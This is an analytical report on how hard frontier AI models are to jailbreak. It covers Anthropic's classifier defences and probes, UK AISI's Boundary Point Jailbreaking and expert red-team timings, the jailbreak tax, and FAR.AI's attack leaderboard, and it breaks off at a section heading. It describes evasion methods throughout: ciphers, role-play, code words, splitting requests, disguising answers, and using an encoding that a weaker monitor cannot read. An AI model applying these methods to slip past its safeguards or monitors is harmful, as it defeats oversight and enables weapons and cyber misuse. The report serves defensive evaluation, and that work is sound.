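Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content, and ran an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had already thrown out prompts that failed even on a model with no refusal training, so the 86% doesn't mean that Claude normally gives in to most jailbreaks. The new classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260. This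 increase in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though it was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

This was a better test than a list of old jailbreaks, since many of the techniques were absent from the training data and some were designed to get around classifiers. But the prompts didn't change in response to what the classifiers blocked, so Anthropic again needed people who could adapt their attacks.

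In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline because it involved feeding Claude parts of the last answer. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals.

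The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real poison would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses those users found. Still, the winning team succeeded within seven days.

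### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testers of the first design found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in 695,000 queries. These were attacks that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of eight questions. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find.

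The attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers. Some split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces, scattered them through a long computer program and had Claude put them back together. Others got Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Such an answer looks harmless to a classifier that has no access to the question.

The fix was to replace the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the question and the answer together. This cut vulnerabilities per query by about half but required 50% more computation.

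To reduce compute, the researchers put a lightweight classifier in front of a better one. The lightweight classifier checks all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of the total. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The largest saving came from a *linear probe*. While Claude processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards after use. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

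p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers find w and b by training on labelled conversations. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing that even a small language model needs. During training, they average the sums over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the scores that the probe and the ordinary classifier gave to jailbreak attempts. They found that the two make different mistakes, so they work well as layers. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. The decision depends on a weighted average of both scores.

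| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

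The classifiers' compute overhead has fallen a lot. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with the version of the old design in the table to 0.05% with the new one. Anthropic describes the improvement as an 87% drop, but it is comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper.

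Robustness probably improved too, though the number of vulnerabilities is small. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about one time in nine. Between some rounds, the researchers also changed the questions, the payments and the Claude model behind the classifiers, which makes the rates harder to compare.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Bounty participants also found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for the system in the table's third row, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty with no universal jailbreak is therefore decent evidence about what bounty participants can do, but weaker evidence about other attackers. Some caution also applies to Fable 5, since SecurityWeek reported that participants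 in its launch bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated attack on classifiers of this kind. Most earlier automated attacks need some measure of how close each attempt came to working, such as the classifier's confidence score. A commercial service usually reveals only whether it blocked the message, which *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* describes as one bit of information per query.

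At the start of an attack on a strong classifier, every attempt is blocked, so the one-bit result ("blocked" or "allowed") gives the attacker almost no information about whether a change made the attack slightly better. BPJ therefore starts with easier texts close to the line between what the classifier blocks and what it allows, where a slight improvement can change the result from "blocked" to "allowed". The search then moves on to harder texts. It ends with a passage that makes the classifier allow a forbidden question placed after it, even one that the search never used.

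According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack beat both of the commercial defences that the team tried it on:

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score on harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | about 660,000 | about $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | about 800,000 | about $210 | 75.6% |

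The score measures how many specific technical details the answers contain. Without the attack, the score against Anthropic's classifiers was 0%. Anthropic confirmed that BPJ would have counted as a universal jailbreak under its bounty rules, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten the classifiers with so little information.

One BPJ run costs a few hundred dollars, but developing the method took months of research. UK AISI withheld the code and some details, and even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack. BPJ only gets past the classifier, so the team needed a separate jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, though that part was much easier.

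The number of queries is a bigger obstacle than the money. UK AISI ran the attack on GPT-5's classifier from accounts that were exempt from bans, but repeated blocks would probably get an ordinary account banned. If half of 660,000 queries were blocked and the company closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts.

This is why UK AISI recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many messages instead of only judging each exchange by itself. A better classifier alone may not help much, because BPJ can search for a way past it too. Both companies have since added measures specifically against BPJ.

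*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers batch-level monitoring as a defence against rivals who copy a model by collecting its answers. The paper concludes that existing monitoring probably detects such campaigns only in hindsight, and notes reports of attackers who spread their queries over accounts in different places. Late detection would still help against BPJ if it came before the search finished, but it would help less against someone who had bought a finished attack and needed only fifty answers.

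Anthropic now reviews a large share of its traffic after the fact. Since June 2026, newer Claude models have assessed each conversation for signs of harm right after answering. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These assessments don't block anything themselves, but they could help investigators find the accounts behind a slow attack.

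### The shrinking cost of a jailbreak to the model

Elaborate jailbreaks tend to make the model less capable, which gave defenders another reason not to worry too much about them. A model that has to decode a cipher, play a character and write in riddles will often get the science wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other.

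Researchers call this loss the *jailbreak tax*. It seemed to provide extra protection without extra work, and that protection might even grow, since better classifiers would force attackers to use more convoluted disguises. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tax still applies to stronger models. All four researchers on the paper work at Anthropic.

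The researchers collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounties, expert testers and academic papers. Nineteen used ciphers and the other nine used methods such as role-play. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, four on biology and laboratory work and one on general science. The questions were harmless, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with and without a jailbreak. For every jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

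If a model gets a share A of the questions right normally and a share J when jailbroken, its relative loss is

(A − J) / A

Averaged over the jailbreaks and question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost 33.1% of its score (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) with its thinking time set to the maximum.

Part of that gap may come from the extra thinking, which only Opus 4.6 received. But the loss also tended to be smaller in stronger models, plausibly because a model that decodes a cipher easily has more capacity left for the question. The researchers found in the transcripts that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

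The loss remained in some cases. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which takes a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall of biological facts. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. A real weapons project probably resembles the longer task more than a multiple-choice quiz, so the loss may still provide some protection in the cases that matter most.

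On these questions, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its ability under BPJ, which leaves the question in plain language and adds a passage that the model can ignore. Zhu and colleagues also tested BPJ with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three Claude models in the study that are protected by Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got through. Complex ciphers could sometimes get past the classifier too, but the model lost about a third of its ability. With BPJ, an attacker no longer has to choose between getting past the classifier and getting a good answer. Passages that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't make the answers any worse, so a stricter classifier wouldn't force attackers to accept worse answers.

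The percentage of performance that a model loses when jailbroken is also a poor safeguard when each new model starts from a higher level. Opus 4.6, jailbroken and thinking at full length, did better on all five sets of questions than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The study covers only one company's models, and most of its 28 jailbreaks don't beat current classifiers. It also assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases stop relying on the jailbreak tax unless someone has measured it for the specific model, jailbreak and task. That seems right even if the average losses differ somewhat in other settings, because an attacker will choose the jailbreak with the smallest loss.

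### What became cheaper and what became dearer

Anthropic's classifiers clearly became cheaper to run. The first prototype was impractical, a later version added nearly a quarter to computing costs, and the one after that added about 1%. This helps security as well as profits, because a company is more likely to run a classifier on all its traffic if it is cheap.

Even a classifier that uses little compute can be switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse, which lasted 11 months. More accurate classifiers would not have helped with those conversations, because the filters were off.

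Claude models with classifiers became harder to jailbreak by hand. Well-known jailbreaks available online still worked on models without classifiers in 2025, but none were among the successful attacks in Anthropic's first bounty. Skilled testers then took about 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak for the first design, and the bounty on the final system ended without one. A hobbyist working for a weekend is now unlikely to get detailed weapons advice from a Claude model protected by classifiers, unless someone gives them a finished jailbreak.

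An expert team now has to spend months developing a method like BPJ only once, and can then attack a new classifier with a few hundred dollars and several hundred thousand queries. How difficult that is depends mostly on how quickly the company notices the queries and how easily the team can open new accounts. UK AISI could not measure either in its GPT-5 run, because nobody was trying to ban its accounts.

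## How long the UK AI Security Institute needs to find a jailbreak

UK AISI, which developed the Boundary Point Jailbreaking attack, also has experts attack new models by hand. It has tested leading models since November 2023, often in partnership with their developers. For a few of those models, the institute or the developer has published how long the experts took to find a universal jailbreak. These times are the closest thing to a public record of whether leading models are getting harder to break.

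### Who attacks, and what stops the clock

Davies and his team at the institute specialize in attacking AI models and do it full time. By the end of 2025, they had been doing this for two years, and their targets had included OpenAI's GPT-5 and the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude. They pose as malicious users and try to extract answers that break the company's own rules. They report the attacks that work, the company tries to fix the weaknesses, and sometimes the team then attacks the repaired version.

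The team is looking for universal jailbreaks, so getting a single dangerous answer doesn't end the search. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a strong universal jailbreak as one that produces forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For its best-known comparison, however, the institute measured how often the model complied with requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. A model can comply and still get the biology wrong, or explain it in terms a beginner can't follow, so UK AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate real risk.

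The time measured is the experts' working time. It can exclude the days an outsider would lose to account bans, because companies sometimes exempt testers from them. The result also depends on how much the testers can see. A tester may be able to read why a filter blocked a message, whereas an ordinary user learns only that it was blocked.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested for the 2025 report but, encouragingly, this took much longer on one newer model. The report compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse, and over seven hours for the second. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the effort required had risen roughly 40-fold.

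For the first model, the expert only had to find and apply an attack that was already public, while the second required a new one. The ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing the public attack, so the comparison doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder. Blocking public attacks still improves security, because a casual attacker would try those. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack similar to the second one.

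Each time is also a single result, and searches involve luck. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching and takes m hours on average. The chance of finding a jailbreak within t hours is then

1 − e^(−t/m)

If the search takes seven hours on average, the expert has a 13% chance of finishing within the first hour and a 14% chance of still searching after 14 hours. Under the same assumption, if two models were equally hard to break, the probability that the second search would take at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r), or 1 in 43 for a 42-fold difference.

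So the increase is probably not just luck, though it would be weaker evidence if UK AISI picked this pair from many because the gap was large. The increase also has a plausible cause, since several companies had added safeguards by then, including OpenAI's training method Deliberative Alignment and Anthropic's classifiers, and were working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

### Other harms and other companies

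Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended categories, and the same model can be much less protected against other kinds of harm. In one of Davies's examples, his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. In UK AISI's tests, some malicious requests got answers without a jailbreak.

This is partly because companies build some safeguards for a single category. A classifier trained to detect requests about dangerous pathogens won't necessarily catch a request for help with fraud. Some categories are also easier to defend because they have fewer legitimate uses. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to turn a pathogen into a weapon, but security staff legitimately ask how to break into computers every day, so a strict filter on hacking would annoy many of the people it was meant to protect.

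The time needed also varies widely between companies. In late 2025, Davies's team could jailbreak some of the latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. Open-weight models were also quick to jailbreak. UK AISI attributes most of the variation between companies to how much work they put into building and testing defences, and to which products they gave their best defences.

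This helps explain why public accounts of jailbreaking conflict. A company can report strong results for a new model on the same day that a user posts a screenshot of it saying something vile. Both may be accurate if the company tested biological misuse and the user asked for something else.

### Capability and resistance to jailbreaks

When Davies began this work, some people expected jailbreaks to become less of a problem as models became more intelligent, because they thought a clever enough model would recognize a trick.

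To check this, UK AISI used attacks from a public competition it had run with the security company Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on the GPQA science questions with how often attacks on that model succeeded, and found an R² of 0.097.

R² measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another. In this case the line predicts a model's robustness from its GPQA score:

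R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the line) / (sum of squared errors using the average)

The second sum comes from guessing the average robustness for every model. R² would be 1 if the line predicted every model perfectly and 0 if it did no better than the average. A value of 0.097 means differences in GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 5%, since the square root of 1 − 0.097 is about 0.95.

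The relationship is weak but positive, so the more capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better. R² doesn't measure the slope of the line, so capability might help somewhat while differences between the companies' safeguards obscure the effect. Davies also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. But these data show nothing like the 40-fold increase in expert time, which he attributes to targeted investment by companies.

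Greater capability can even help an attacker. UK AISI gives the example of a model that can interpret an unusual language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot. The attacker can then use it to discuss a forbidden subject with the model without the monitor detecting it.

This evidence suggests that robustness depends on work that a company has to choose to do, separately for each kind of harm it wants to prevent. If greater intelligence alone made models more robust, every developer's models would improve together. Whether models keep getting safer therefore depends partly on whether companies choose to do this work.

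### Six hours for GPT-5.5

In 2026 the published results moved from biology to hacking. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with additional safeguards against cyber misuse. A fast classifier sent conversations about cybersecurity to a second model, which compared each answer with a list of threats and blocked high-risk answers.

OpenAI described UK AISI's test in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in "agentic" settings, in which the model carries out a task over many steps.

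OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version before the card came out because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testers. Those were separate attacks, so the result doesn't show whether UK AISI's jailbreak, or a variation on it, still worked.

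### GPT-5.6 Sol and the automated search

OpenAI's next release, in July 2026, was GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI added classifiers that monitor Sol's internal activations, an approach similar to Anthropic's probe. If they detect a possibly harmful answer, the system pauses the answer and runs another check to determine whether to block it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

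Before the launch, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using several techniques, including reinforcement learning. The search used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI models).

OpenAI scored the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, by counting how many of them Sol could complete:

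| Conditions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards before repairs | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards after repairs | 0% |

Sol kept almost all of its ability under the jailbreak, so the reduction came from the safeguards. The 0% applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had studied in order to stop it.

This is a harder test than asking for one forbidden answer, because each task can involve hundreds of interactions with software tools. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task, since it expects a serious cyberattack to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak has a 98% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step, and one block ends the attempt, it will last 100 steps only 13% of the time. An attacker therefore needs a very reliable jailbreak or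 a way to resume after a block.

UK AISI tested Sol's safeguards in "several rounds", according to OpenAI, with repairs along the way, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some let Sol carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbroken Sol also appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI says the experts "often" developed the jailbreaks within hours, but it doesn't give the number of rounds or the time for each.

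So a very large automated search did not make the safeguards secure against a few skilled people. Some of the rounds may have happened before OpenAI acted on what its own search found. But UK AISI expects more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, and it would have little reason to if the repairs had fixed the underlying weakness.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the same access. UK AISI could see the exact wording of the policies, the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Security researchers call this *grey-box* access because the tester can see part of the system's internals. OpenAI gave testers this access to help them find weaknesses faster than outsiders could.

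A few hours may underestimate the time a criminal would need, because someone who can read why a filter objected doesn't have to guess what to change. It is unclear how much longer an outsider would take, and secrecy may help less than expected, as it did with the prompt-injection defence MELON.

OpenAI also says it responds to what testers find. By launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. This is a weaker claim than the one it makes about four private red-teaming organisations, whose findings it says it fully mitigated before launch. Fixing a reported jailbreak stops people from using that method, but it doesn't show how long the next one will take to find.

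UK AISI also measured what the models could do in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Sol in seven. The simulated network was simpler than a real one and had no active defenders, so the results don't show that Sol could break into a well-protected bank. But if the two models take about the same effort to jailbreak, an attacker can do more with the same effort by jailbreaking Sol.

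### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated its cyber capability "Critical", the first of the company's models to reach that level. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more harm than one of Sol.

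OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes no UK AISI result in its account of red-teaming for jailbreaks, so it gives no time to compare with the earlier ones. UK AISI did publish a test of Astra later that month, but it measured how often the model carries out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Evidence from OpenAI and its contractors suggests that Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra without its outer safeguards refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, though OpenAI had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Astra also did better against automated attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation, which OpenAI had not used in training.

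Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock behaviour the policies forbid and leave the model able to do the relevant work. These testers were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving them the checking model's reasoning, which it did provide for Sol. OpenAI's own red-teamers had more access and found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place and is still testing them.

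This suggests that Astra is harder to jailbreak than Sol, but OpenAI chose the criteria, the access and the testers. A test by UK AISI's team would be more informative because that team jailbroke both of the previous models.

### Whether the times are still rising

The published times look like this:

| Model | Kind of harm | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
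| Earlier of the unnamed pair | Biological | About 10 minutes | Used a public attack |
| Later of the unnamed pair | Biological | Over 7 hours | Needed a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Final repair not verified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Often within hours | Testers saw inside the safeguards |

The apparent end of the rise in 2026 may reflect a change in what was tested. The 2025 figures are for biology, and the 2026 ones are for hacking, where many legitimate requests resemble malicious ones. On OpenAI's own difficult test sets, Sol's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of cyber cases. A team that needs six hours to find a cyber jailbreak might well need longer to find a biological one on the same model.

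The ten minutes that Davies's team needed for non-biological harms in 2025 may be a fairer baseline for the cyber results. Six hours is 36 times as long. This comparison is also imperfect, because Davies was describing a different model and didn't say which harms the ten minutes covered. But OpenAI was adding cyber safeguards during this period, and it says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it has strengthened them with every launch since February 2026. Cyber jailbreaks of its models probably became much harder to find between 2025 and April 2026.

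There is no sign of a further rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but there is no good evidence against one either. The testers knew more about Sol's safeguards and had just been attacking a similar system. Either advantage could offset a real improvement in the defences. Small differences in the times also mean very little. Under the simple model above, two equally resistant systems would produce times at least as far apart as six and seven hours in about 92% of comparisons.

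### What a time in hours leaves out

A very short time to a first jailbreak is a useful warning sign. If an expert can break a model in ten minutes with a public attack, many other people can too. A longer time is harder to interpret, partly because it covers only the first success. In the tests on Sol, every round produced another universal jailbreak, which is probably more informative than how long any one of them took, because it suggests that many remained to be found.

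Automation also makes the measure less reliable. Someone who already has a working program such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking could spend only minutes of their own time on the next jailbreak, even if the program still needs many queries. Recording both human time and the number of queries would show whether an attacker needs a rare skill, or mainly money and many accounts.

A better series would keep the harm and the level of access fixed, use several independent teams, and report the time for every round, including rounds in which nobody succeeded. UK AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of its trends report, which would be a good place for these figures. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. That could make results easier to compare between developers, though a severity rating alone wouldn't show how hard a jailbreak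 was to find.

Even imperfect safeguards may be worth having for the delay they cause. UK AISI expects that any dangerous ability of the best models will eventually become cheap enough for others to reproduce, including people who add no safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can postpone when malicious users get easy access to it. The institute calls the time before then an "adaptation buffer", during which software companies could fix vulnerabilities, for example, and governments could prepare. If an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, the safeguards hardly delay a group that employs such experts, but they delay everyone else for longer if the experts don't share what they find.

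## Four flagship models under the same attacks

UK AISI's published times cover only a few models, and the type of harm tested and the testers' access varied between tests. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, made a more even comparison in July 2026 by running the same 1,500 attacks on four companies' leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and Sol withstood every attack, while Gemini and Grok each failed against hundreds.

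### 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 parts

A jailbreak usually combines several tricks. FAR.AI's researchers put together a collection of 67, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums and a few of their own invention. They rewrote most of the published tricks instead of copying them, because companies often block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak. The collection contains:

- 23 ways of presenting the harmful request, such as a gap to fill in an invented technical manual
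- 21 additions that make the model more compliant, such as a false claim of authority
- 17 ways of disguising text, such as encoding it or putting it in an image
- 6 follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail

These parts fit together in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from parts that tend to work.

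The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information with few innocent uses, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, it tried 24 more, and if at least half of those succeeded, it ran all 72. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any domain, so a technique that only gets answers about explosives would qualify.

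| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones on Grok (77% compared with about 6%) and Gemini (46% compared with 2%). None of the expert's 500 combinations worked on Fable 5 or Sol, which is better evidence of robustness than the 1,000 random failures.

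The counts exaggerate the number of separate weaknesses. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 "distinct universal jailbreaks" for Grok. But the expert kept reusing a small set of effective parts, so many of these jailbreaks are variations on each other.

### Where the weaker models held

Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models. No attack that worked reliably on Grok in other domains worked reliably in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, therefore overstates the result when it claims that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information from Grok in every domain tested.

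Part of the reason may be where the companies put their filters. FAR.AI also sent each request without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked it before the model started to answer. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biological requests and Grok's blocked more than 80%, but neither blocked any of the cyber requests. This fits UK AISI's observation that companies defend biology most heavily. Anthropic's service blocked every request in all five domains. Defences other than blocking requests in advance can also work. Sol resisted the attacks in chemistry even though OpenAI's service rarely blocked plain chemical requests before the model started to answer.

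The biological result also has a weakness in its grading. FAR.AI used a small OpenAI model to grade the answers and checked it against 600 answers that its staff had labelled. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every biological jailbreak, one that worked every time would score only 67%, short of the 75% needed. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, some of the zeros may be grading errors.

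This matters less for the strong models. The staff also checked 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors or near-predecessors of the two models that withstood the attacks. After reviewing the disputed cases a second time, they found no successful jailbreaks among the 200.

### What "none in 1,000" proves

Suppose that a fraction p of all possible combinations work on a model. In a random sample of n combinations, the share that work will differ somewhat from p, typically by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. FAR.AI uses the *Wilson interval*, which includes every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. This captures the true value about 95% of the time. If the observed share is zero, the condition is

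p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which rearranges to

p ≤ 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

With n = 1,000, the upper limit is 0.38%, so by FAR.AI's grading, at most about one random combination in 260 is a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol.

With more than 100 million possible combinations, even a rate as low as 0.38% would mean around 380,000 working jailbreaks. The 0.38% limit applies only to combinations drawn in the same way from the same parts. On Gemini, the expert's combinations worked about 26 times as often as the random ones, so a low rate for random combinations doesn't guarantee a low rate for someone who chooses them well. The sample also doesn't cover tricks outside the 67 or attacks that adapt to the model's refusals.

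### Where the $14,200 comes from

For Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI divided its total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It couldn't do this for Fable 5 and Sol, since it found none, so it estimated a minimum instead. The estimate assumes an attacker who picks combinations at random and tests each one until he finds a universal jailbreak. Leaving out a correction for near-duplicates, his average cost is

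price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried per success

Only the last factor is unknown. If 1,000 combinations contain λ universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none is about e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". Any rate above three in 1,000 would probably have produced at least one success, so FAR.AI takes three in 1,000 as the highest plausible rate. At that rate, an attacker has to try about 333 combinations per success.

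The attacker also has to check that a jailbreak works reliably. FAR.AI calculates that this takes 103 requests, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one. Testing 333 combinations 103 times each takes about 34,300 requests, so $14,200 is about 41 cents per request.

A sensible attacker would drop a combination that failed the first eight requests rather than send all 103. FAR.AI's cost model includes an attacker who screens combinations this way, yet its minimum cost for him is still $14,200. If nearly every combination fails the screening, as one would expect with Fable 5 and Sol, the arithmetic above gives only about $1,100. For the same attacker outside biology, FAR.AI estimates $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The ranking of the models therefore seems reliable, but the "hundredfold" gap in FAR.AI's publicity depends on how one calculates the costs.

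The minimum also depends on the size of the test. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it tenfold, even if the models were the same. Since it is a minimum for the *average* cost, a lucky attacker could pay much less.

### Why government testers got through

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which it calls "dynamic". These attacks require a separate search against the live model, and running a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

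The difference in attack methods explains how Sol could have a perfect score here even though UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing. UK AISI's experts could see what had triggered the safeguards and adjusted their attacks in response. FAR.AI's program only sent a prepared message, sometimes followed by a second. Sol can resist ordinary combinations of known tricks and still be jailbroken within hours by skilled people who study its refusals. A run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330, so $14,200 is not the lowest possible price of an attack.

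An attacker can also adapt without special software by continuing the conversation. In 2026 researchers at the networking company Cisco tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI and others this way. They rephrased requests that a model had refused, split tasks across several messages and played roles. Infosecurity Magazine reports that no model was completely safe, which doesn't mean much on its own because a few successes among many attempts would be enough to produce that result. In December 2026 Gray Swan similarly found, using its new tracker of AI hazards, that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

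Cisco also found that Grok became much easier to manipulate with its reasoning mode on. FAR.AI expected extra reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, so it ran Grok at its highest reasoning level. If Cisco's finding applies to Grok 4.5, some of those 448 jailbreaks may be due to that setting.

### Whether new versions are more robust

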